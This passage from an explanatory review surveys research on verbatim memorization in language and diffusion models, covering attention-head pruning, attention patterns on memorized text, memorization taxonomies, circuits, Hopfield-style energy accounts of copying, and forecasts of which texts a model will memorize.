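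They trained the gates for 1,000 steps on small batches of text and kept the settings from the step with the lowest loss relative to the intact model. They did this once with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels. They computed the final scores on parts of each benchmark that they had not used to set the gates.

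To measure recall, they needed sequences that each intact model could reproduce. For two Pythia models they drew 20,000 from the public list that Biderman and colleagues had compiled at *k* = 32. For GPT-2-XL they searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of the unreleased data behind GPT-2, and found 5,540 sequences at *k* = 32. These are the results for the heads that were redundant on WikiText:

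| Model | Heads left | WikiText perplexity | Sequences reproduced, *k* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 5,540 → 473 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 20,000 → 2,875 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 20,000 → 3,500 |

Removing 729 heads from GPT-2-XL cut its verbatim recall by 91.5% and slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text. The LAMBADA gates removed fewer heads, and recall fell less, by 64 to 80% at *k* = 32. Accuracy on LAMBADA changed by about half a percentage point or less.

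These effects are large, but the test could not detect any increase in recall. It included only sequences that the intact model reproduced perfectly, and nobody counted sequences that the pruned model might newly reproduce. Exact recall also fails if a single token is wrong. A pruned model with a 7.4% chance of error at each token would reproduce only 8.5% of 32-token suffixes, the share GPT-2-XL retained, even though it could still predict most of each text correctly.

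Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report performance only on the benchmark that guided the pruning, which consists of Wikipedia articles. A head that helps with source code, software licences or web boilerplate, but not with Wikipedia articles, would therefore count as redundant. Much memorized text is of those types, so the pruned models may have lost some general ability on the kinds of text they no longer reproduce.

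Pruning does not change the remaining weights, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not present it as unlearning. If MLP layers store the continuations, the text may still be there after the heads that helped retrieve it are gone. A longer prompt or a different decoding method might recover some of it.

### Removing heads at random

Any sufficiently damaged model will stop reproducing its training data, so as a control, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model, and averaged the results.

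| Model | Perplexity, chosen heads removed | Perplexity, random heads removed | Sequences left, chosen | Sequences left, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 9.16 | 146.82 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 7.32 | 18.30 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.73 | 17.20 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

Random removal also suppressed recall, but it ruined GPT-2-XL and badly damaged both Pythia models. The Pythia rows are the best evidence that the gates acted selectively. At *k* = 32, the models without the chosen heads recalled less than the randomly pruned ones, although they predicted Wikipedia far better. The advantage was smaller at *k* = 16 and almost disappeared at *k* = 50.

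At least one of the GPT-2-XL controls is unreliable. Its random-removal counts are 140, 330 and 910 for the three values of *k*, and the same three numbers appear in the results for LAMBADA, where the control removed 558 heads instead of 729. Two sets of five random draws with different numbers of heads would almost never produce three identical averages, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The Pythia counts differ between the two experiments, as they should.

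The results also provide a rough test of whether each head handles its own examples, as in the theorems. If so, the share of sequences the model still recalls after heads are removed should be close to the share of heads that remain.

| Model and benchmark | Heads left | Sequences left, *k* = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, WikiText | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-2-XL, LAMBADA | 54% | 20% |
| Pythia 2.8B, WikiText | 61% | 14% |
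| Pythia 2.8B, LAMBADA | 76% | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B, WikiText | 63% | 18% |
| Pythia 6.9B, LAMBADA | 76% | 36% |

Recall falls much faster than the number of heads, so most sequences must depend on several heads. If each sequence needed *m* particular heads and random removal left a fraction *s* of the heads, about *s* to the power *m* of the sequences would still be recalled. All four Pythia controls fit an *m* between 3.1 and 3.6. Real dependence is surely less clear-cut, and some of the loss comes from general damage, but the results are far from one head per sequence. The WikiText and LAMBADA gates also selected different heads, and both reduced recall, which fits Huang and colleagues' conclusion that verbatim memorization is intertwined with a model's general abilities.

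The theorems concern how much a layer could memorize if its weights were chosen for a given number of heads, so removing heads after training does not quite test them either. GPT-2-XL lost heads that its other components had learned to rely on, whereas a model trained with 471 heads from the start could adapt to having fewer. Training several models with different numbers of heads on the same text would be a direct test.

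### Sharper attention on memorized text

Because the proof by Mahdavi and colleagues depends on saturated heads, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro thought saturation might also be involved in real recall. They counted how often a head put more than 95% of its weight on a single token, both in memorized sequences and in an equal number that the model did not reproduce. They also measured attention entropy and the logit margin, which is the difference between the scores of the model's two most likely next tokens before the final softmax.

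| Measure | Pythia 2.8B, intact | Pythia 2.8B, pruned | GPT-2-XL, intact | GPT-2-XL, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, memorized relative to other text | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| Entropy per head, memorized minus other text | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Logit margin, memorized text | 8.79 | 3.60 | 7.68 | 3.86 |
| Logit margin, other text | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

In both intact models, attention was more saturated and had lower entropy on memorized text than on other text. The entropy differences are small. Pythia's heads averaged 2.08 on memorized text and 2.21 on other text, and the two figures for GPT-2-XL differ by less than 2%. Saturation separates the two kinds of text better because it counts only extreme peaks. Saturated heads also more often attended to the same token.

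The margins differ most. A margin of 8.79 makes the most likely token about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up, while a margin of 3.60 makes it 37 times as likely. Pruning therefore made the model much less confident when recalling memorised text, but barely changed its confidence on other text.

The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely, with entropy on memorized text rising to 3.65 in Pythia and 3.53 in GPT-2-XL. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suspect this happened because removing some heads changes the input to later layers, but they did not test this.

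They describe their account of the mechanism as correlational. Saturation, agreement and confidence fell together, which does not show that one caused another. The comparison texts were also not matched for predictability. The reproduced sequences include many lists, templates and repeated phrases, which can sharpen attention even when they are not memorized.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

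Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the sequences that Pythia models reproduce into three classes, using *k* = 32:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate.
- **Reconstruction** covers sequences that repeat a short phrase or count upwards, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model could complete these without ever having seen them.
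- **Recollection** covers everything else, meaning rarer text with no such template.

They chose six copies because that was where the perplexity of memorized sequences was furthest below that of other sequences. Among heavily duplicated texts, the difference almost disappeared, so perplexity no longer helped to tell which ones the model had memorized.

Recitation accounted for most memorized sequences in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorized sequences at 70 million parameters to 11.3% at 12 billion, while reconstruction hardly increased. Recollection also grew fastest in relative terms during most of the 12-billion-parameter model's training, so repeated exposure to the same popular texts cannot explain all the new memorization.

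Prashanth and colleagues then predicted memorization by fitting a separate logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to each class. The inputs included the number of copies, the number of similar passages, token frequencies, compressibility and perplexity, none of which describes attention. Together, the three regressions predicted memorization better than one regression fitted to all sequences, and better than three fitted to classes that a search procedure chose. Low prompt perplexity made recitation more likely, and rare tokens made recollection less likely.

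### Classifying attention maps

If the three classes reflect different mechanisms, a model's attention patterns might differ between them. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) tested this with convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier. For a 64-token sequence, each head produces a 64 × 64 grid of attention weights, which resembles a grayscale image. A repeated phrase shows up as a diagonal line and a line break as a vertical bar. A convolutional network recognizes such shapes wherever they occur in the grid.

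They merged the grids of all heads in each layer by taking either the maximum or the average, so the classifier received one picture per layer. They trained the classifier on 4,000 sequences from each class and tested it on 2,000 more, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They kept training short so that the classifier would learn only conspicuous patterns.

The score was the F1 of the worst class. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. With the classes of Prashanth and colleagues plus a class for non-memorized text, the score was 64.7%. Dentan and colleagues then tried 53 other ways of dividing the sequences, and the best one reached 89.0%. It has three classes:

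- **Guess** is memorized text whose suffix largely follows from its prefix, because the text fits a template or the two halves overlap heavily.
- **Recall** is all other memorized text.
- **Non-memorized** is text that the model does not reproduce.

Part of the improvement comes from having three classes instead of four. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect, the score rises from about 53% to 84%, and other definitions of guessing barely change this. A version that kept the original reconstruction class but merged recitation with recollection scored 87.7%, so most of the gain comes from no longer separating texts by their number of copies.

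Neither of the two best classifications used duplication. Dentan and colleagues conclude that duplication makes memorization possible but doesn't change its nature, and that a licence with 1,000 copies produces no attention pattern distinct from that of a rare text the model also recalls. This fits the crosstalk calculation, in which extra copies only help a text pass the retrieval threshold.

The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim. In the published counts from Dentan and colleagues, the classifiers identified 77% of recited sequences correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They were least accurate on recollection, at 67%, and when wrong, they labeled it reconstruction nearly twice as often as recitation. So recollection seems to be a mixture, much of it templates that the original rules missed, which agrees with the hand-checked examples from Huang and colleagues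 in the previous section. Recited text does have a partly recognizable look, but this could be due to its content rather than its number of copies, since boilerplate has a typical layout.

### Lower layers, upper layers and circuits

Studies that try to locate memorization have reached conflicting conclusions. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, examined the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters, 12 layers). They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could complete exactly with 12,422 that it could not, and calculated how strongly the loss for each group depends on each weight. For memorized paragraphs, this dependence was relatively greater in the lower layers.

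Head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a token is. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its collection of rare words and use that as a query to look up the rest. This is close to a retrieval theory, and it fits the finding by Dinh and colleagues that OLMo 2 recalls a book less well when it cannot use the book's characteristic words. In one newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" made the exact match 45 tokens shorter, although the word came about 20 tokens before the suffix. On average, however, changing a token disrupted memorized paragraphs less than other paragraphs, and a different method of tracing the effect pointed to other components.

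Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, instead traced verbatim recall to the later layers. They worked with GPT-Neo and Pythia models of 1.3 to 12 billion parameters and disabled attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself. This sharply reduced verbatim recall in the last quarter of the layers, with little effect on standard tests of reasoning and language, but in early layers it impaired both recall and test performance.

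Their theorems help explain the difference. They bound how much the output changes when a layer loses its attention, and each later layer can multiply that change by up to

$$(1+\lVert W\rVert)(1+\alpha)$$

where ‖*W*‖ measures how much the layer's MLP can stretch a vector and *α* is the attention weight that the last token gives to itself. A factor of 1.2 per layer would allow a 38-fold increase over 20 layers. This is only an upper limit, but it shows why a change near the output can be small. A small change may be enough to replace one token in a 50-token suffix without affecting a multiple-choice answer. The experiment therefore shows that late attention is necessary for exact recall and less so for other tasks. It does not show that early attention plays no part, because disabling early layers breaks recall and everything else together.

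Dentan and colleagues propose that the two studies looked at different kinds of text. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, their classifiers relied most on the lower layers to identify guessed text, with a peak at layer 6, where diagonal lines in the attention maps link the suffix to similar phrases in the prefix. For recalled text, the classifiers relied on the top layers, where tokens attend to their immediate neighbours, and for non-memorized text they relied more on the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the sequences Stoehr and colleagues used were snippets of code, whose strict syntax makes the continuation easier to guess.

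This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A region that helps a classifier recognize recall may not be one the language model uses to produce it. The models also differ about 100-fold in size. Disabling attention layer by layer, separately for guessed and recalled sequences, would test the proposal directly, and Dentan and colleagues suggest such an experiment.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked which connections matter instead of which layers. A circuit is a small set of connections between heads and MLP layers that reproduces some behaviour of the whole model. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the small GPT-Neo model had memorized and shortened each prompt until the model left the memorized text and wrote something else. Around these turning points they built two sets of paired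 prompts:

- To study how recall **starts**, they paired a prompt at the turning point with a similar, non-memorized passage after which the model naturally chooses the same token that the memorized text would need.
- To study how recall **continues**, they took one prompt and added either the next memorized token or the token that the model preferred.

They then swapped internal signals between the two prompts in each pair to find the connections responsible for recall. Starting recall took 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and continuing it took only 14. The starting circuit also controlled continuation. Disrupting it reduced the share of cases in which the memorized token was the model's top prediction from 97% to 12%. The 14-connection circuit could not control the start of recall.

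Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit. The two prompts in each continuation pair differ only in their last token, so the 14 connections may do little more than pass on that token's identity. Both circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the paired prompt. The results therefore depend heavily on how they constructed the pairs.

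Blocking recall also worked on other kinds of text. On web pages, the 14-connection circuit cut the share of correct memorized tokens from 90% to 4%. Using the circuit to bring a model back to the memorized text raised the share only from 5% to 24%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model uses memorized content, while the content itself is spread widely through the network. That would reconcile their results with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorized passages are hard to disturb. It would also fit a memory in which attention provides the address and other weights hold the text, though the experiments do not test where the text is stored.

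### Detecting recall and predicting it

All these attention signals come from a trained model that is already processing the text, but they could still be useful while the model generates text. Stoehr and colleagues suggest training a classifier on internal signals to detect memorization as it begins, so that the model could be steered away from the passage. Such a detector would not need a searchable copy of the training data.

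The classifiers from Dentan and colleagues cannot yet detect regurgitation before it happens. Their attention maps cover all 64 tokens, including the 32-token suffix, so the model has already produced the text by the time the map is complete. Testing a version limited to the 32 × 32 corner for the prefix would show whether attention predicts regurgitation in advance.

A practical detector would also have to work on data in which memorized passages are rare. The test data were balanced, with one third of the sequences in each class, and the classifiers mistook about 10% of non-memorized sequences for memorized ones and missed about 3% of memorized ones. At the same error rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 passages were memorized, the classifiers would correctly flag about 970 passages and wrongly flag about 10,100. Longer training might reduce these errors considerably. Attention maps would also have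 to outperform simpler signals such as the logit margin, which a program can read directly from the model's output. Neither Dentan and colleagues nor Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro made that comparison.

Most of the attention measurements come too late to inform a decision about whether to train on a text. The only predictors in this line of work that are available before training are those that Prashanth and colleagues calculate from the data alone, such as the number of copies. Their perplexity values come from a trained model. Attention could still help if someone ran a candidate text through an earlier version of the model, recorded how its heads responded, and then checked whether the model memorized the text after training on it.

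## Image and text diffusion models that copy their training data

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, are the most favourable case for a retrieval theory of copying because the training images are the stored patterns in their mathematics. By contrast, Hopfield accounts of language models have to assume that training texts can take the place of tokens in the prompt.

### Denoising as a lookup among training images

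A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to each image, ranging from a little to enough to hide the image completely, and a neural network learns to estimate the original. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the noise at each step.

If the training set consists of the images *ξ*₁ to *ξ*ₖ and the noise has variance *s*, the best possible estimate of the original behind a noisy image *x* is

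$$\hat{x}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}w_\mu\,\xi_\mu,\qquad w_\mu=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x-\xi_\mu\rVert^2/2s)}{\sum_\nu\exp(-\lVert x-\xi_\nu\rVert^2/2s)}$$

This is the same kind of lookup as in in-context denoising, but the keys and values are now training images. The estimate is one step downhill on the energy

$$E(x)=-2s\ln\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\xi_\mu\rVert^2}{2s}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=x-\tfrac12\nabla E(x)$$

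which Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, identify with a close relative of the modern Hopfield energy. The inverse temperature is 1/(2*s*), so it rises as the noise falls.

For example, suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy image has brightness 4. With *s* = 25, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 and the estimate is 4.0. With *s* = 4, the estimate is 0.8, and with *s* = 1 it is almost exactly 0. As *s* falls during denoising, the estimate therefore moves from a blend of the training images to a single one.

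*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* notes that a network that computed this estimate perfectly would generate only copies. Real networks can generate new images because they compute it imperfectly, so the theory treats originality as failed recall. Krotov and colleagues compare this to how people blend several events into a false memory.

### Two, nine and a thousand points on a circle

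The tutorial by Krotov and colleagues illustrates this failure with training data that are points on a circle of radius 1. They trained small diffusion models on different numbers of points and mapped the energy each model learned.

With 2 points, the minima were at the training points, and the model reproduced them. With 9 points, the first minima absent from the data appeared. Research on associative memory calls these spurious states. With 1,000 points, the generated samples lay close to the circle all the way round. For infinitely many points, the energy at distance *R* from the centre is

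$$E(R)=R^2+1-\frac1\beta\ln I_0(2\beta R)\;\approx\;(R-1)^2$$

where *I*₀ is a standard function (a modified Bessel function) and the approximation holds for large *β*. The angle doesn't appear in the formula. The energy is a circular valley with a level floor, so the model has no reason to prefer a training point to any other point on the circle.

Spurious states can come from the noise or from the network's imperfect learning. In the one-pixel example, when the variance is 25 or more, the energy has a single minimum at 5, which is not a training image. The noise alone causes this minimum. As the noise falls, the minimum splits into two, which move towards 0 and 10. A spurious state that remains when the noise is almost gone must come from imperfect learning.

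It is unclear which kind the circle example shows, because *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, which includes the same example, gives the noise variance of the energy map as 0.15 in one place and 0.00001 in another. At 0.15, two isolated points share a minimum if they are less than about 0.77 apart, and at least one pair among nine points on this circle must be that close. At 0.00001, the distance is 0.006, so nearly all new minima would be the network's own.

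### Detecting copies and spurious states

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for the same sequence in four sets of real images. For each set they trained 38 models, using anywhere from 2 images to the whole collection, and had every model generate four times as many images as it had trained on. They then measured how close each generated image was to its nearest training image and to its nearest neighbour among the other generated images:

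- A **memorized** image is very close to a training image.
- A **spurious** image is not close to any training image, but the model generated nearly the same image at least twice.
- A **generalized** image has no close match in either set.

The definition of a spurious image assumes that a minimum attracts many starting points, so a model should return to it repeatedly. One model trained on clothing produced near-identical shirts with one sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none.

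Copying gave way to new images over these ranges:

| Dataset | Images available | Copying begins to fall | Copying levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 50,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| LSUN-Church (church buildings) | 126,227 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

In every dataset, spurious images peaked between the two phases, as the theory predicts, but they were never common. On CIFAR-10, they peaked at about 4% of generated images, when the training set had 5,862 images.

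The exact percentages depend on the method. Pham and colleagues chose the distance thresholds by hand for each training size, after inspecting the distances and some borderline images. When they generated eight times as many images as the model had trained on, the peak on CIFAR-10 rose from 4% to about 6%, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a second copy of a rare image. Some images in the generalized group may therefore be spurious states that appeared only once. Simple images, such as two plain drawings of the digit 1, may also resemble each other without sharing a minimum.

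A separate test avoids some of these problems. Pham and colleagues added noise to generated images and measured how much they could add with the model still recovering the same image. The model could generally recover memorized images from the most noise, spurious images from less, and generalized images from almost none. This is good evidence that at least many of the repeated images are attractors.

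The shape of the energy around the images gave less consistent results. Memorized images should lie in steep-sided minima and generalized images in flatter regions. The three groups separated at many training set sizes on MNIST and LSUN-Church, but they overlapped heavily at every size on CIFAR-10.

Pham and colleagues also examined Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model whose training set was too large to search fully. Exact copies had the steepest surroundings, and images that the model repeated with small changes, such as a different rug pattern, had surroundings of intermediate steepness. They picked these examples by hand, so the results can't show how common spurious states are in a large model.

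### Could the theory have predicted the transition?

Pham and colleagues found the transition sizes by experiment. They started with 500 training images, repeatedly doubled the training set, and then trained 30 models within the range where copying declined. The theory predicted that spurious images would appear between the two phases, but not at what training-set sizes.

Capacity formulas for random patterns do not help much in predicting when a diffusion model will copy its training data. Krotov and colleagues note that real images resemble each other, and that this similarity lowers the critical number of patterns far below the exponential capacity of a modern Hopfield network.

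A rough alternative is to use the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, and an LSUN-Church image at the size used here takes 98,304. The table compares the number of uncompressed images a model could store at that capacity with the number of training images at which spurious images peaked.

| Dataset | Parameters | Images that would fit | Observed peak |
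|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 million | 1,300 | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 5,200 | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 27.4 million | 1,000 | 4,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 109.7 million | 4,000 | 6,086 |

The estimates are within a factor of five, which is closer than one might expect from a figure measured on small transformers and random tokens. But they overstate the effect of model size. Quadrupling the parameters should quadruple the number of images a model can hold, but the peak rose only 2.3-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.25-fold on LSUN-Church. How much capacity each image uses is also unknown, because images compress well and a generated copy needs to match only within a threshold. Adjusting that amount could improve the fit, but only after someone had measured the transition.

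So far, the theory predicts the order of the phases and the direction in which model size moves them, but it describes the transition size only after the fact. It also has the untested implication that an unusual image, far from all the others, keeps its own minimum at higher noise levels, so a model should keep copying that image after it has stopped copying more typical ones. Measuring the total share of copies can't confirm this.

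### Stopping before the copies appear

A rival account, proposed by Bonnaire and colleagues in 2025, explains the transition by training time. According to the summary in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, a model begins to generate good images after a time that does not depend on the size of the training set, and begins to memorize after a time that grows in proportion to that size. Between these two times, it produces good new images. Stopping training then should prevent most copying, even if the model has enough capacity to memorize the whole training set.

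The experiments by Pham and colleagues can't show whether models trained on more images copy less because they lack the capacity to store them or the time to memorize them, since all models for a given dataset trained for the same number of steps. Each CIFAR-10 model made 500,000 updates, with 128 images per update for all but the smallest training sets. A model with 5,862 training images therefore saw each one about 10,900 times, while a model with all 50,000 saw each one 1,280 times.

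Training the same models for longer would distinguish between the explanations. If only training time matters, doubling the number of updates should move the CIFAR-10 peak from about 5,900 images to about 11,700. If the models have already reached their capacity, the peak should barely move. Both explanations could be true at different scales, with training time determining how much a model copies until it reaches its capacity.

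Anyone who wants to prevent copying needs more data or a smaller model if capacity is the limit, but can save a copy of the model early if time is the limit. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* cites work by Favero and colleagues (2026) suggesting that larger architectures may have a shorter period of good generation before memorization sets in.

### Why the sign of attention entropy changes

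Text-to-image models also contain attention layers, so their attention can be compared with that of language models. In their cross-attention layers, the queries come from the partly denoised image, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported that memorized prompts produced higher cross-attention entropy than other prompts in the text-to-image models of the time, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that memorized text had slightly lower entropy in GPT-2 and Pythia.

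The diffusion energy predicts that when a model copies an image, the weights *w* in the denoising formula concentrate on that image, so their entropy over the training set is low. No layer of the network contains a list of these weights, and both measurements of attention entropy concern a different quantity, how attention is spread over tokens in the prompt.

A retrieval theory can fit either result. If one rare word identifies a training text, attention can concentrate on that word, which gives low entropy. If a whole caption identifies a training image, the model may need to attend to many of its words, which gives high entropy. The theory doesn't specify whether a model will learn to identify training examples by one word or by many, so it can explain the direction of each result only after the result is known.

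Low entropy doesn't always indicate a precise lookup either. Suppose a head puts 93% of its weight on the marker at the start of a prompt and 1% on each of seven words. Its entropy is 0.39, although it extracts almost nothing from the words. If a memorized caption spreads the weight equally over all eight tokens, the entropy rises to 2.08, even though the head is now using more of the prompt as a cue.

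A model's confidence in its output is a more consistent signal of memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found a much larger gap between the top two next-token scores on memorized text. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* likewise reports near-zero output entropy on training sentences in text diffusion models trained on very little data. But even models that have stopped memorizing predict some tokens with near certainty, possibly because those tokens belong to common idioms or fixed grammatical patterns. Confidence on training text therefore still needs to be compared with confidence on matched unseen text.

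### Repairing damaged sentences

A classic associative memory can complete a pattern from any large enough part of it. An ordinary language model is a poor test of this prediction because it always generates text from left to right. A text diffusion model starts with a whole sequence of damaged or missing tokens and can use context on both sides of a gap.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* tests models that learn to repair text in which some tokens have been replaced with random ones. The input doesn't mark the replaced tokens, and the model may change any token. The 162 models had about 24, 135 or 384 million parameters and were trained on between 0.01% and 100% of a standard collection of English sentences. Researchers then replaced tokens in 5,000 training sequences and 5,000 unseen ones and counted how many of the originals each model restored.

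Models trained on the smallest shares of the data restored their training sequences perfectly but failed on unseen text. One of them changed tokens in unseen sentences that had not been damaged. With more data, the recovery rate fell for training text and rose for unseen text until the two rates were equal. The largest models needed the most data to reach that point.

The training task helps explain why such memories form without an explicit energy. In a simplified version with binary tokens and a single weight matrix, the update that a training pattern makes to the weight between positions *l* and *m* is proportional to

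$$x_l x_m\,[1-\tanh(M_l)]$$

where *Mₗ* is the margin by which the model predicts the correct value at position *l*. The first part is the classic Hopfield storage rule. The second shrinks as the margin grows, like the error-based updates in language models, so training mainly widens the narrowest margins. Once every token has a wide margin, the model can still predict each one after errors appear elsewhere in the pattern. In simulations with random strings of 250 bits, models trained this way tolerated at least as much damage as the margins guaranteed.

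At small training sizes, the prediction holds well. The model recovers the missing tokens wherever the surviving ones are in the sequence. At full size, it recovers seen and unseen text equally well, so the test no longer detects memorization on average, although the average could hide a few memorized sentences. Recovery also differs from extraction, because a model might reliably restore a damaged training sentence yet almost never produce it from pure noise.

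### Filling gaps and continuing a prefix

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the definition of extraction to text with gaps. They study masked diffusion models, which hide tokens behind a blank symbol and learn to fill them in. A sequence counts as extractable for a chosen set of blanks if the model fills all of them correctly within *n* attempts with probability at least *p*. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the number of attempts needed is

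$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For *q* = 1%, it takes 69 attempts to have a 50% chance of success. Extraction from a prefix is the special case where all the blanks come at the end.

The number of denoising steps also affects how likely a text diffusion model is to reproduce a passage. A model that fills several blanks in one step chooses each word independently, so it can't use one as a clue to another. Suppose it has a 60% chance of filling each of two blanks correctly, but a 95% chance on the second once the first is filled correctly. It gets both right 36% of the time in one step and 57% of the time in two. For a passage with 25 such pairs, filling each pair in two steps makes the model nearly 100,000 times as likely to reproduce the whole passage.

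Luo and colleagues assume that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. Under this assumption, they prove that splitting the process into finer steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, as long as the order of filling is fixed. They tested both the assumption and the result. In one example, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, recovered part of an email address from its training data when it worked in several steps but failed in one. Because the proof assumes that a larger fragment is at least as good a cue as a smaller one, it isn't independent evidence for associative memory.

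When Luo and colleagues gave diffusion and ordinary language models the same kind of prefix, the diffusion models reproduced substantially less personal information. Prefix prompts are closer to how ordinary models are trained, since those models learn to continue prefixes, while masked diffusion models learn to fill random gaps. A diffusion model that doesn't reproduce an address when given a prefix might still do so if the prompt included words from both sides of the address.

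Infilling tests can also exaggerate memorization, because the words on both sides of a blank can make it easy to fill. A model can complete "the capital of France is ___, on the Seine" without having seen the sentence. A fair comparison would keep the number of visible tokens fixed, place them at the beginning, at the end or at random, and run the same test on similar unseen text. If any fragment can serve as a cue, how much better the model does on training text than on unseen text should depend on how well the visible tokens identify the passage, and placing them at the start should help little beyond that.

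Existing evidence suggests that ordinary language models would fail this test. Luo and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which models that learn a relation in one direction fail to use it in the other, and report that LLaDA outperformed GPT-4o at completing text in reverse. Both kinds of model use transformer attention, so the ability to start from any fragment seems to depend on which gaps the model learned to fill in training. The similarity between attention and a Hopfield update does not account for this factor.

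## Forecasting which texts a fine-tuned model will memorize

The best forecasts of which texts a model will memorize combine simple measurements made before training and use no theory of retrieval. These forecasts are the baseline that a retrieval theory needs to beat.

### Small models and early checkpoints

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict what a large model would memorize using models that took less computation to train. They used the Pythia models because all of them saw the same data in the same order. They treated the list of sequences each smaller model memorized as a forecast for the model with 12 billion parameters, and did the same with lists from early checkpoints of the large model itself. This table gives the computation for each forecast as a share of the large model's training computation, estimated as parameters times training tokens.

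| Source of the forecast | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Pythia 12B, stopped early | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia 12B, stopped late | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The large model memorized nearly everything on the short lists, but the lists missed much of what it memorized. Only forecasts that used most of the compute of a full training run had high recall. Biderman and colleagues had hoped that engineers could place sensitive documents at the start of training and stop the run if the model memorized them. With a recall of 50% at the earliest checkpoint, engineers would miss half of the memorized documents.

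The crosstalk calculation would lead one to expect high precision with low recall. If a larger weight matrix reduces the number of copies needed to memorize each text, the larger model should memorize everything the smaller one did and more. But any account in which some texts are easier to memorize than others implies the same thing.

### Six measurements of the starting model

In November 2026, Borkar and colleagues got much better forecasts for fine-tuning. They took one million sequences of 128 tokens from each of six sources: web pages (FineWeb), books (PG-19), mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath), code (The Stack), chatbot conversations (WildChat) and company emails (Enron). They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B on each source for one pass, then checked which sequences were 50-extractable. They excluded memorized sequences that the model could already reproduce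 before fine-tuning.

For each sequence, they computed six features without fine-tuning the model on the dataset:

- **Text:** how far a compression program can shrink the sequence.
- **Loss:** its perplexity, and how much the loss varies from token to token.
- **Gradient:** the size of the gradient, and how far the loss on the sequence falls after one step of gradient descent on that sequence alone, both in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss.

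After each trial step, they restored the original weights. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on these features and a record of which sequences a fine-tuned model had memorized. The method therefore needs labels from one earlier fine-tuning run, but the new dataset and model can differ from the ones used in that run.

They measured how well the scores ranked the sequences with ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen memorized sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-memorized one. Suppose two memorized sequences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-memorized sequences score 0.5 and 0.1. The memorized sequence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

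For Pythia 1.4B, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.900 on WildChat to 0.999 on PG-19 and varied little between three repeated fine-tuning runs. For the other two models, it ranged from 0.850 to 0.996. These tests excluded near-duplicates, so the classifier had to predict memorization that simple repetition does not explain.

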